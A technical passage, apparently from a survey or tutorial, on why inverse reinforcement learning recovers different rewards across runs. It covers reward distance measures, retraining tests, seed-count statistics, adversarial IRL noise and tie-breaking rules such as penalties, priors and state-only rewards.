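$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is the next state that the environment really produces, and $V^\pi$ is the value function of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The next steps divide each canonical reward by its size and measure the distance between the results.

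In the two-state world, a random policy has a value of −1.83 in both states under the myopic reward. Under the destination reward, its values are −1.83 in A and 0.17 in B. The canonical rewards are ±0.69 in both cases, as in the table, whether or not the destination reward depends on the next state.

The drawback of a STARC distance is that it applies to only one environment. If the door out of A jams and the rewards depend only on state and action, the distance between the same two rewards rises from 0 to 0.28, on EPIC's scale from 0 to 1. It should rise, because the two rewards no longer produce the same behaviour. Someone who plans to reuse a reward in a new environment should therefore compute the distance with that environment's transitions.

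Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC has no such guarantee. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

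In larger environments, computing the distance requires estimating the value function, which Nyanhongo and colleagues criticise as resource-intensive. The estimates can also be noisy. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0 but was about 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2. A random reward scored 1.38 and the true reward's negative 1.71, so the order was sensible, but the magnitudes were not. Anyone who measures variance across runs this way should first measure the distance between a reward and its own shaped copy, to learn how much distance noise alone produces.

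### The PointMaze test

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC distance predicts the results of training a policy on a learned reward. In their PointMaze task, a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by four methods, two of them versions of adversarial IRL trained on 100,000 time steps of expert demonstrations. They froze each reward, trained new policies on it with 9 seeds, and scored those policies with the true reward. They repeated the policy training in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

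| Reward | EPIC distance to true reward | True return of policy trained alongside it | True return of new policies, same maze | True return of new policies, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
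| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage (built to mislead) | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, small distances went with good policies and large distances with bad ones. The distance of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6, so after canonicalisation that reward was closer to the negative of the true reward than to the true reward itself. Yet the policy trained alongside it did as well as the policies trained on the true reward, so an experimenter who checked only that policy would have called the run a success.

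The distances in the table use a mixture of random and expert movement as the coverage distribution. The choice matters for the Mirage reward, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it is larger than at the goal. Its distance is 0.02 under random movement and close to zero under expert movement, because neither reaches that spot often. The distances of the four learned rewards changed by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and their order stayed the same.

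We can learn almost nothing about across-run variance in IRL from this experiment, because its 9 seeds trained policies on a single fixed reward per method. Gleave and colleagues ran adversarial IRL with 5 seeds, but the results varied so much that they kept only the run with the highest true return. The paper doesn't report the spread among the five rewards, which is the quantity we would want here.

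### Training a new policy on the recovered reward

The returns in the table come from a *retraining test*, in which an experimenter freezes the reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch and observes how the policy behaves. To compare two runs, the experimenter can train one policy on each run's reward and check how often the two policies choose the same actions. This comparison needs no canonicalisation and measures behaviour, which is what most users care about.

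Comparing rewards by training policies is also slow. For 25 comparisons on a simple one-dimensional task, Gleave and colleagues needed 17 seconds with a quick version of EPIC and estimated that training policies with 3 seeds would take over four hours. If a policy performs badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. In the second maze, policies trained on the preference-based reward even beat those trained on the true reward, probably because the preference-based reward was easier to optimise. A good result applies only to the environment tested, as does a low inverse learning error.

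In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied when retraining fails. All the methods they tested learn from preferences between pairs of short trajectories, not from demonstrations. During reward learning, a policy called the sampler trains on the current reward and supplies the trajectories for comparison.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For each amount of sampler training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More training made the samplers better but the new policies worse. Their explanation is that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good trajectories, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the bad behaviour that a new policy starts with.

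A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent is rewarded for staying in the inner one. The samplers rarely visited the outer room, and the reward networks sometimes assigned it high rewards by accident. Over 20 seeds, some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler.

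Demonstrations may well cause the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, because an expert's recordings contain even less bad behaviour than a sampler's. The adversarial IRL rewards in PointMaze fit this pattern. The policy learned alongside each reward was good, but policies retrained on that reward were poor. Retraining can work, however, and McKinney and colleagues cite an IRL method by Ni and colleagues whose retrained policies matched the expert.

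Retraining and EPIC distance do not always agree. On a 10-by-10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that the learned rewards moved further from the true reward after 400,000 steps of sampler training, while new policies trained on them performed as well as before. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found a similar disagreement for four methods that revise a reward over five rounds. The trained policies improved, but the rewards stayed about as far from the benchmark's own reward as random rewards are. A study of across-run variance should report both measures because they measure different things.

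### A design that separates the sources of variation

The score of one retrained policy reflects the demonstrations, the randomness of the IRL run, the randomness of policy training and luck in the evaluation episodes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary each one while holding the others fixed:

1. Make several sets of demonstrations, either by recording new ones or by drawing whole trajectories with replacement from the existing ones.
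2. Run the IRL method with several seeds on each set.
3. Train several policies, with different seeds, on each recovered reward.
4. Evaluate each policy more than once, with fresh episodes.

Four sets of demonstrations, five IRL seeds and three policy seeds give 20 rewards and 60 policies. If $n_d$, $n_r$ and $n_p$ are those three numbers, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{demo}}}{n_d}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{IRL}}}{n_d n_r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{policy}}}{n_d n_r n_p}$$

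where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source and the last includes evaluation luck. The formula adapts one that Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used to separate training seeds, test maps and evaluation noise in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training more policies on each reward reduces only the last term. McKinney and colleagues, for example, retrained 50 policies per setting, but these came from only ten rewards. Suppose the variance between rewards is 4 and the variance between policies trained on the same reward is 1. The average of the 50 scores then has a standard error of 0.65, but treating them as independent would give 0.32.

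Comparing the rewards requires no retraining. Twenty rewards, five from each of four sets of demonstrations, form 190 pairs, 40 of which share their demonstrations. The average EPIC or STARC distance across those 40 pairs, minus the distance that noise alone produces, reflects the randomness of the IRL runs. If the average distance is larger for the other 150 pairs, the demonstrations also contribute to the variation. Because each reward appears in 19 pairs, the 190 distances provide much less information than independent measurements would, and four sets of demonstrations give only a rough estimate of the demonstrations' effect.

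To test a remedy, the experimenter should run the method with and without it on the same demonstrations and seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that using the same seeds makes the comparison more precise if the two versions tend to do well on the same seeds, and is otherwise equivalent to an ordinary unpaired comparison.

The choice of score affects how many runs are needed. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent with 30 seeds each and evaluated every agent three more times. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred, because 76% of its variance was evaluation noise. Whether a run recovered the reward is also a yes-or-no verdict, so the distance between rewards is likely to be a better score.

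### What three or five seeds can establish

Two runs are enough to show that a method is not reproducible if the distance between their rewards clearly exceeds the noise. Three or five seeds give only a rough estimate of how large the variation is. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three seeds, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.8 to 1.5 times with twenty. Showing that a remedy halves the across-run standard deviation therefore takes far more than five seeds.

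Averages are easier to estimate, but three seeds are still very few. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, measured how the 95% confidence interval for a final score narrows as seeds are added. The interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the eight tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, and experimenters who stopped at three would have been overconfident.

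With three runs per method, a test based on ranks alone can never show a difference between two methods at the usual 5% threshold. Even if all three runs of one method beat all three runs of the other, the probability of a complete split in either direction by chance is 10%. With five runs each, it is 0.8%, so five seeds can establish a difference if it is large enough that the two methods' results don't overlap. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between paired runs with 80% probability takes about 32 seeds.

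*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how results from three seeds can mislead. It tested a self-improvement method and counted how many problems each run lost for every problem it gained. The first run lost 0.55, which looks like progress, but the other two lost 1.53 and 1.33. The paper reports this spread instead of calculating a combined p-value from three seeds.

An experiment with few seeds is also likely to miss occasional failures. If one run in five goes badly wrong, three seeds will all look fine 51% of the time and five seeds 33% of the time. It takes 14 seeds to bring that below 5%. Such failures also make the results depart from the normal distribution that the simplest calculations assume. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that this can make a test's stated error rates wrong. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, do not solve the problem.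 According to *Position* (2024), making them reliable with more seeds would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing in its benchmark comparisons. An experimenter who can do only five runs should publish all five results, since readers can learn more from them than from an average and an interval.

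## How training randomness changes the recovered reward

The six runs by Cao and colleagues all used the exact policy, so they differed only in their starting values. Most IRL runs have to estimate the policy from samples, using reinforcement learning that doesn't fully converge, and errors in that estimate can affect the recovered reward.

These errors can do more harm than the starting values. A run with a noisy policy can recover a reward well outside the feasible set, one that produces the wrong behaviour even in the original environment.

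### Errors in the inner loop

With an exact inner loop, the commuter example ends at a reward of −0.69 per stop sign. If the inner loop always stops early and returns a policy that responds to the reward only 90% as strongly as it should, the outer loop keeps lowering the reward until that policy takes the ring road 80% of the time, which happens at −0.77. If the policy instead responds 10% too strongly, the result is −0.63.

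Both runs match the commuter's behavior exactly, because each reward compensates for the error in its run's policy. The error shows up only when someone properly trains a new policy on each reward. The new policy takes the ring road 82% of the time under the first reward and 78% under the second.

Sampling adds a random error. If the program estimates the policy's average from ten simulated trips, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25 stop signs, which shifts the reward at which the averages agree by roughly 0.4. With 1,000 trips, the shift is about 0.04. Drawing new trips in every round also helps, because the errors partly cancel over many small steps. Repeating the inner loop for each candidate reward would also average out some of the randomness in training, but it would not correct a tendency to stop training early.

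### How policy noise enters an adversarial reward

Adversarial IRL doesn't wait for the inner loop to finish. It trains the reward and the policy in alternating steps, using a classifier called the discriminator. Kim and colleagues give its formula, which comes from Fu, Luo and Levine's 2018 version of the method:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a|s)}$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a move came from the demonstrator rather than the current policy $\pi$. In the standard version, $f(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $r$ is the reward the run returns and $\Phi$ is a learned potential. Training alternates between adjusting $f$ so that $D$ rises on the demonstrator's moves and falls on the policy's, and improving the policy on the current reward.

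We can work out which $f$ the best possible classifier would have. If it sees equally many moves from both sources, its answer for each kind of move should be the demonstrator's share of those moves. Let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's policy, and let $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ be the fractions of time that the demonstrator and the current policy spend in state $s$. Setting $D$ equal to the demonstrator's share and solving for $f$ gives

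$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

The current policy's action probabilities cancel, but how often it visits each state still affects the recovered reward. If the policy visits a state less often than the demonstrator does, the reward for every action in that state goes up, and if it visits more often, the reward goes down. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the second term is zero and $f$ equals $\log\pi_E$, which is the myopic reward in the two-state world.

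Until then, any error in the policy's visits directly causes an error in the reward. The table shows $f$ in the two-state world, where the demonstrator chooses to be in B next 80% of the time, for three policies the learner might have when training stops. The last column shows how a new policy behaves after being trained to completion on that reward, with the discount factor at 0.5 as before.

| Learner chooses B | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go | New policy chooses B |
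|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2.01 | −0.63 | −0.09 | −1.48 | 84% |
| 80% | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| 84% | −1.39 | 0.00 | −0.27 | −1.66 | 78% |

Staying in B has a higher reward than leaving A in the first row, but a lower reward in the third. The demonstrations are the same for both rows, and the only change is when training stopped. Within each state, the difference in reward between the two actions is always 1.39.

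The last column also shows how the policy oscillates as the reward and policy are updated in turn. A learner at 70% produces a reward that moves the next policy to 84%, and the reward from that policy moves the following one to 78%. If both steps run to completion, each round reverses the sign of the error in the log-odds and multiplies its size by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.5, the error soon becomes negligible, but with 0.99, more than a third of it remains after 100 rounds.

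Real implementations take small steps, which damp the swings in an example this simple. But they also estimate the visits from limited samples, which keeps introducing new errors. Kim and colleagues' method, SC-AIRL, takes one classifier step per round and reuses samples from the last five rounds, so its reward reflects a mixture of recent policies.

The recovered reward can also vary because of the potential $\Phi$. If actions have predictable results and $r$ may depend on the action, many combinations of $r$ and $\Phi$ give the same $f$, and therefore the same classifier. In standard adversarial IRL on the street-crossing data, the potential term accounted for 35% to 44% of the variance of $f$ for the median participant, depending on the seed.

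Adversarial training also has difficulty when a task can be done well in several ways. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that adversarial IRL did poorly on simulated robotics tasks of this kind, even with ample demonstrations. They conjecture that the cause resembles mode collapse, in which an image generator trained against a classifier produces only a few of the kinds of image it should. An adversarial policy might likewise settle on one good behaviour and neglect the rest. If so, which behaviour it settles on could well depend on the seed.

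### Three seeds of SC-AIRL

SC-AIRL (State-Conditional Adversarial IRL) drops the potential and trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. On the street task, the four policies use 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. The classifier compares a participant's moves with an equal mixture of these policies. After 20,000 rounds, the reward and policies are fixed, and a small network called the router learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

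Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 52 pedestrians and repeated this with three seeds. In the runs that used all the recorded episodes, SC-AIRL predicted 76.7% to 76.8% of actions correctly across seeds. With two other router designs, accuracy also varied by at most 0.5 percentage points across seeds. But the rewards from two of the seeds correlated at only 0.798.

On these runs, changing the method affected the recovered reward about as much as changing the seed. SC-AIRL's reward correlated at 0.784 with the reward from ordinary adversarial IRL without a potential when both used one seed, and at 0.764 when both used another.

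These are Pearson correlations between raw rewards. For each participant, Kim and colleagues computed both rewards for all five possible actions in every recorded state, correlated the two lists, and then averaged the correlations over participants. Shaping can still affect these correlations when $\Phi$ is dropped from the method, because $r$ can contain a shaping term of its own. The lists also mix differences between actions with differences between states, and in the two-state table only the differences between states depended on when training stopped. The correlation of 0.798 therefore does not show how differently an agent would behave under the two rewards.

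A second set of runs held out some episodes for testing and included more comparisons. The table gives the average correlations on the training episodes for the street task and on a sample of all episodes for the highway task. Ordinary adversarial IRL includes the potential unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Rewards compared | Street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL, different runs | 0.798 | 0.873 |
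| Ordinary adversarial IRL, different runs | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| SC-AIRL and ordinary adversarial IRL, same seed | 0.751 | 0.857 |
| Ordinary adversarial IRL with and without the potential, same seed | 0.807 | 0.885 |

On the street task, changing the method altered the recovered reward slightly more than changing the seed did. For 46 of the 52 participants, the correlation between methods was lower than the correlation between SC-AIRL seeds. The highway task showed no such gap.

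Training noise also lowers the correlation between methods, so the methods themselves disagree less than the correlation of 0.751 implies. If the two methods recovered the same reward apart from independent noise, we would expect a correlation of about 0.82 on the street task, the geometric mean of 0.798 and 0.847. Dividing 0.751 by 0.82 gives roughly 0.91, the correlation we would expect if each reward were averaged over many seeds. The same calculation for the highway task gives about 1. These estimates are rough because runs with the same seed may share some noise, but they suggest that most of the apparent disagreement between the methods comes from variation between runs.

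When Kim and colleagues changed the planning depths from 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the old and new rewards had a median correlation of 0.85, which is higher than the correlation between two seeds with the same depths.

The averages hide some poor cases. For one highway driver, two runs of ordinary adversarial IRL gave rewards that correlated at 0.415.

The stable accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, partly because it is an average over 52 people. If the seed affects each person independently, this average varies about seven times less than one person's accuracy. Kim and colleagues computed the reward correlations for each person before averaging, so averaging does not hide the differences between runs in the same way. The router learns directly from the participants' recorded actions, which makes the predictions of different runs more similar whatever their rewards.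 The policies also received a fixed bonus or penalty at the end of each episode for succeeding, colliding or running out of time, so part of their training signal was the same in every run.

Some coarse features of the reward stayed the same across seeds. Kim and colleagues sorted the street situations into ten categories by location and distance to the nearest car. In all ten, the reward was higher for walking forward than for waiting, for every seed and both methods. Yet in six of the ten, the participants waited more often than they walked forward. According to the formula for the ideal $f$, SC-AIRL's reward should have matched the participants' preferences, so training probably ended some way from the ideal. The training data left out the waiting at the start of each episode, which may explain part of the mismatch.

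### Bayesian model-based IRL

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes BM-IRL, a method that alternates between good and mediocre results during training. BM-IRL estimates the demonstrator's reward and their beliefs about how the environment works at the same time, using recorded data without access to the real environment.

Each reward update starts from a recorded state. The method simulates one path that follows the demonstrator's action and another that follows an action from the current policy, then raises the reward along the first and lowers it along the second. It simulates both paths with a learned model of the environment that is still changing. The inner loop also takes only a limited number of steps before each reward update.

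Wei and colleagues trained BM-IRL on three simulated robots, with three datasets each and five seeds per combination. After the final round, they evaluated each policy over ten episodes. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, BM-IRL's scores were low on average and varied widely across seeds. RM-IRL, a simpler variant that simulates a single path from each recorded state, did better on that dataset, but BM-IRL's best scores during training were about as good as RM-IRL's. BM-IRL can alternate between periods of near-optimal and medium performance, so part of the spread may reflect where in this cycle each run stopped.

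Wei and colleagues think that comparing two sampled paths gives a weaker and noisier learning signal, and that training the environment model at the same time probably adds instability. They measured this instability only in policy scores, so the reward may have varied just as much, or the policy may have fluctuated while the reward stayed fairly steady.

A smaller experiment does show the recovered rewards, on a 5-by-5 grid where the agent travels to one corner. When the method put almost no weight on the accuracy of the environment model, the reward spread to squares far from the goal, and the model allowed impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. With more weight on accuracy, the high rewards stayed near the goal. The experiment compared settings, not seeds, but it shows that an error in the learned environment model can distort the reward. If the model differs between runs, the reward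 is likely to differ too.

### Rewards far from the data

In many neural networks, the learned reward far from the data depends on the initial weights because the networks are built from units that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Suppose a network learns a reward for driving speed from data that never exceeds 50 km/h, and one of its units has a threshold of 60. That unit outputs zero on all the data, so the slope of the loss with respect to its weights is zero and training leaves them at their initial values. If the unit adds 0.1 per km/h above its threshold in one run and subtracts 0.1 in another, it makes the two rewards differ by 4 at 80 km/h, even if they agree below 50.

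Adversarial training fills some of these gaps, because the policy's mistakes become examples for the classifier. But a good policy makes few mistakes, so late in training the classifier gets few examples of bad behaviour. McKinney and colleagues blamed the same shortage for failures in retraining.

Kim and colleagues' measurements fit this account, but only weakly. On the street task, the correlation between rewards from different SC-AIRL seeds fell from 0.798 on the training episodes to 0.772 on new ones. For ordinary adversarial IRL, it fell from 0.847 to 0.837. The new episodes came from the same people doing the same task, so the rewards were still being tested close to their training data. The drop might be larger in less familiar situations.

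Malomgré and Simoens used a reward model that scores a state by how well a network trained on the demonstrations can reconstruct it. In earlier experiments, this model gave high rewards to states unlike the demonstrator's. Malomgré and Simoens give the example of a walking robot that gets a high reward for an unusual stationary pose and learns to hold it. Their remedy is to lower the reward around such states. They did not compare initialisations, so their results don't show whether the mistaken rewards appear in the same places in every run.

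### Too few demonstrations

In the commuter example, different samples of ten trips gave different rewards. Gleave and Habryka show how large this effect can be when the reward has many adjustable numbers. Their learner had to find a separate reward for each square of a 9-by-9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. They ran each experiment with five seeds and scored each recovered reward by how well its optimal policy performed under the true reward.

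Standard maximum causal entropy IRL needed at least 50 trajectories to produce a good policy, even with the best seed. After 100 trajectories, several seeds still produced policies with a negative total reward. A program can compute the policy exactly on a grid this small, so most of the variation between seeds probably comes from the trajectories each seed generated.

Gleave and Habryka's own method also used 1,000 trajectories from each of two related tasks and penalised rewards far from the average across tasks. With a medium penalty, all five seeds gave a near-optimal policy after only two trajectories from the target task. With a weak or strong penalty, the results varied widely when there were few trajectories. For the strong penalty, this may be because the reward depended too much on the other tasks' trajectories. By 20 trajectories, all three penalties gave near-optimal performance.

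These scores are again measurements of policies, not of the rewards themselves.

### The same seed on different processors

For each combination of settings and seed, Malomgré and Simoens trained eight simulated four-legged robots for 300 episodes to walk through a shared corridor, then recorded outcomes such as collisions per robot. When they repeated the experiment, the outcome of policy training changed in 443 of the 832 combinations.

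Their method builds the reward from demonstrations before policy training starts, so a rounding difference during policy training cannot change the reward, as it can in adversarial IRL, where the reward and policy are trained together.

Rounding differences can grow quickly. Common 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to roughly one part in ten million. If an initial difference of that size doubled every ten updates, it would be as large as the quantities themselves after about 230 updates. Not every training process amplifies differences this way. The other 389 cells gave identical results in both sweeps.

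The same problem may affect comparisons between seeds. Kim and colleagues trained their models on five different Linux machines and an Apple workstation, so some of the difference in results between seeds could come from the processors. To isolate the effect of the seed, an experimenter should run every seed on the same type of processor.

### Recovering a language model's reward without an inner loop

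*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these sources of noise. It starts with two versions of a language model, from before and after training on some reward. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and four from the original. A reward network then learns to score the trained model's response highest.

The reward is learned without reinforcement learning, so no inner loop adds noise. Potential shaping doesn't add variation either, because the method treats a whole response as a single choice with no later states. Beigi and colleagues prove that ideal data would determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The network also starts from a pretrained language encoder instead of entirely random weights, which probably makes the runs more alike.

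Across the five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and the known reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The 95% confidence intervals, from three seeds per model, were only ±0.01 to ±0.02. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs of responses improved both accuracy and precision, raising the correlation from 0.79 ± 0.03 to 0.89 ± 0.01. Doubling the data to 100,000 pairs made no further difference to the correlation.

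Beigi and colleagues also ran a retraining test, which measures policies. They trained new language models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the new models' responses over those of the originally trained models 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

The narrow intervals describe each seed's accuracy, not how well the seeds agree with each other. Two rewards that each have a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the true reward can have a correlation with each other anywhere from 0.58 to 1. To check whether a diagnosis depends on the seed, an auditor would need to subtract each prompt's average reward and then correlate the three recovered rewards with each other.

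## Selecting one reward with priors and penalties

Many rewards reproduce the demonstrator's policy, and even a run with no training noise has to return just one. By default, the starting values determine which one. A *selection rule* uses a second criterion, such as size or simplicity, to rank rewards that fit equally well. If one reward ranks above all the others, every run that exactly solves the problem returns that reward.

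The demonstrations play no part in this ranking, so the rule recovers the true reward only if the true reward happens to rank first.

### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell proposed an early rule of this kind in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For each state, they calculate how much value the demonstrator would lose by taking the next-best action, and they choose the reward that makes the sum of these losses largest. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, connect this rule to opportunity cost, the value of the alternatives that an agent gives up.

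Doubling a reward doubles every loss, so the rule needs a limit on the size of the rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a maximum for each reward and a penalty on the sum of their absolute values. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

Suppose the agent in the two-state world always leaves A and stays in B. In each state, the wrong action leads to a next state worth $R(B)-R(A)$ less than the one the right action leads to. If the rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty coefficient is below 2, the rule returns −1 for A and 1 for B. If the coefficient is above 2, the rule returns 0 for both, which is the constant reward that Ng and Russell wanted to exclude. At exactly 2, many pairs tie and the result depends on the solver.

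The gap of 2 between the states' rewards comes from the limits of −1 and 1, not from the demonstrations. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, and they judged it by the policy it produces.

### Maximum entropy selects a policy

Gleave and Toyer describe maximum entropy as a way to break ties. Among policies whose average feature totals match those of the demonstrations, the method selects the most random one. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints, one for each feature.

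This determines the policy, but it determines the weights only if none of the conditions is redundant. In the commuter example, the number of minutes on every trip is 14 minus twice the number of stop signs, so a policy that matches the commuter's average number of stop signs also matches the average number of minutes. If we raise the weight on stop signs by 2 and the weight on minutes by 1, every trip's reward rises by 14 and the policy stays the same. The two rewards recovered from different starting values, (−0.14, +0.28) and (−1.34, −0.32), differ by a multiple of this change.

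### Penalties on the size of the reward

Subtracting a small multiple of the sum of squared rewards from the maximum-entropy objective singles out one reward. For any fixed policy, the expected total is a linear function of the rewards. The best achievable total is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Because the objective subtracts this total, it can have a flat ridge but no separate peaks. The penalty curves the ridge so that it has a single highest point. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, this point approaches the feasible reward with the smallest sum of squares.

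In the two-state world with the entropy-regularised agent, that reward is the one gradient descent reached when it started from 0: −0.83 for staying in A, 0.28 for going from A, 0.83 for staying in B and −0.28 for going from B. With the penalty, an exact run reaches this reward from any starting point, so the variance across runs is zero. But the result is wrong if the true reward is the myopic or the destination reward.

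A penalty on absolute values instead selects a reward of −0.92 for staying in A, 0.92 for staying in B and zero for both moves. It also selects the same reward every time.

The selected reward can depend on the units. For the commuter, the sum-of-squares penalty selects −0.14 per stop sign and +0.28 per minute. If the analyst records the same trips in hours, the penalty selects −0.69 per stop sign and +0.02 per hour. In the new town, the car takes the 20-minute route 95% of the time under the first reward and 67% under the second.

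### Priors that look neutral

A size penalty is equivalent to a *prior*, an assumption about which rewards are likely before anyone sees the data. Penalising the sum of squares amounts to assuming that each reward value comes from a normal distribution centred on zero and then choosing the most probable reward function.

This favours some policies over others, even though it sounds neutral. If we draw the four rewards in the two-state world independently from the same normal distribution, always moving is the best policy in 30% of draws and always staying in 13%. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a uniform prior between −1 and 1 can also favour some policies over others.

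They instead propose a prior that gives every policy equal weight, and they average the feasible rewards under it. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, this average is the logarithm of the policy, up to scale and a constant, because each feasible reward corresponds to one choice of the value function $v$, and the choices are spread evenly around zero, so $v$ averages to zero. In the two-state world, the average is the myopic reward.

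Planning with this average gives an optimal policy in the original environment but tends to repeat the demonstrated actions in a new one. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every movement action on a grid, the resulting policies still mostly chose the same actions as the expert.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) also consider a more cautious criterion, choosing whatever performs best under the least favourable feasible reward. This does not require assuming that any particular reward is the true one.

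### Rewards that depend only on the state

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is a stronger constraint because it excludes most of the feasible set. Cao and colleagues worked out when this constraint leaves only one reward, up to a constant.

Suppose that each action has a certain outcome. If the reward is the same for every action in a state, any preference between two actions must come from the states they lead to:

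$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}=\gamma\,[v(s_1)-v(s_2)]$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states that follow actions $a$ and $a'$. The agent's choices in $s$ therefore reveal the difference in value between $s_1$ and $s_2$. Call two states *linked* if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The agent's choices determine every difference in value, and so the whole reward up to a constant, if and only if chains of links connect all the states.

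In the two-state world, the agent in A can reach either A or B, so A and B are linked. The equation gives a value gap of 2.77, as before. For the traveller who alternates between towns and trains, the two are not linked, because no state leads to both a town and a train. If the traveller could sometimes stay in a town for a second day, that choice would link towns and trains.

When outcomes are uncertain, links between states are not enough. In a world with only one action, every state may be reachable from every other, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the condition, from the 2018 paper on adversarial IRL, did not state the role of actions precisely enough to rule out such cases. Their general condition is that only a constant $v$ gives all the actions in each state the same expected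 next value. This is guaranteed if the states are linked and each state has as many independent actions as possible next states.

Even when the condition holds, so that the reward is identifiable in principle, the recovered reward may be unstable. In the two-state world, an error of 0.1 in the estimated log-ratio of the probabilities changes the value gap by 0.2. If "go" moved the agent only one time in ten, the same error would change the gap by 2. Different samples of demonstrations could then produce very different rewards.

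When the probabilities are estimated, usually no state-only reward fits them exactly, so Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit. If the agent leaves A 80% of the time but stays in B only 70% of the time, its choices in A imply a value gap of 2.77 and its choices in B imply 1.69. The least-squares fit gives a gap of 2.23.

### The trade between variance and bias

A method's average squared error is its variance across runs plus its squared *bias*, where bias is the distance from the average recovered reward to the true one. A selection rule can reduce the variance to zero, but its effect on the bias depends on the true reward.

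The table shows this for the two-state world. The first row is for gradient descent without a penalty, starting from four values drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The last three columns give the average squared error for three possible true rewards, after subtracting each reward's average to remove the harmless constant. "State-only" means that B is worth 2.77 more than A.

| Rule | Across-run variance | Tries the jammed door | Error if truth is myopic | Error if truth is destination | Error if truth is state-only |
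|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random starts | 1.00 | varies | 1.38 | 3.61 | 7.15 |
| Average of the feasible set | 0 | 80% | 0 | 5.00 | 9.61 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0 | 75% | 0.38 | 2.61 | 6.15 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 0 | 72% | 1.07 | 1.45 | 4.27 |
| State-only reward | 0 | 50% | 9.61 | 0.75 | 0 |

Every reward in the table reproduces the 80% policy exactly, and each of the four rules gives the same result on every run. But the prediction of how often the agent would try a jammed door depends on the rule.

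The sum-of-squares penalty reduces the error by exactly 1.00 whatever the true reward is. The unpenalised runs are scattered around the reward that the penalty selects, so they have the same bias, and the penalty removes only the scatter. The state-only restriction is riskier: its error is zero if the true reward depends only on the state, but about seven times the error of using no rule if the true reward is myopic.

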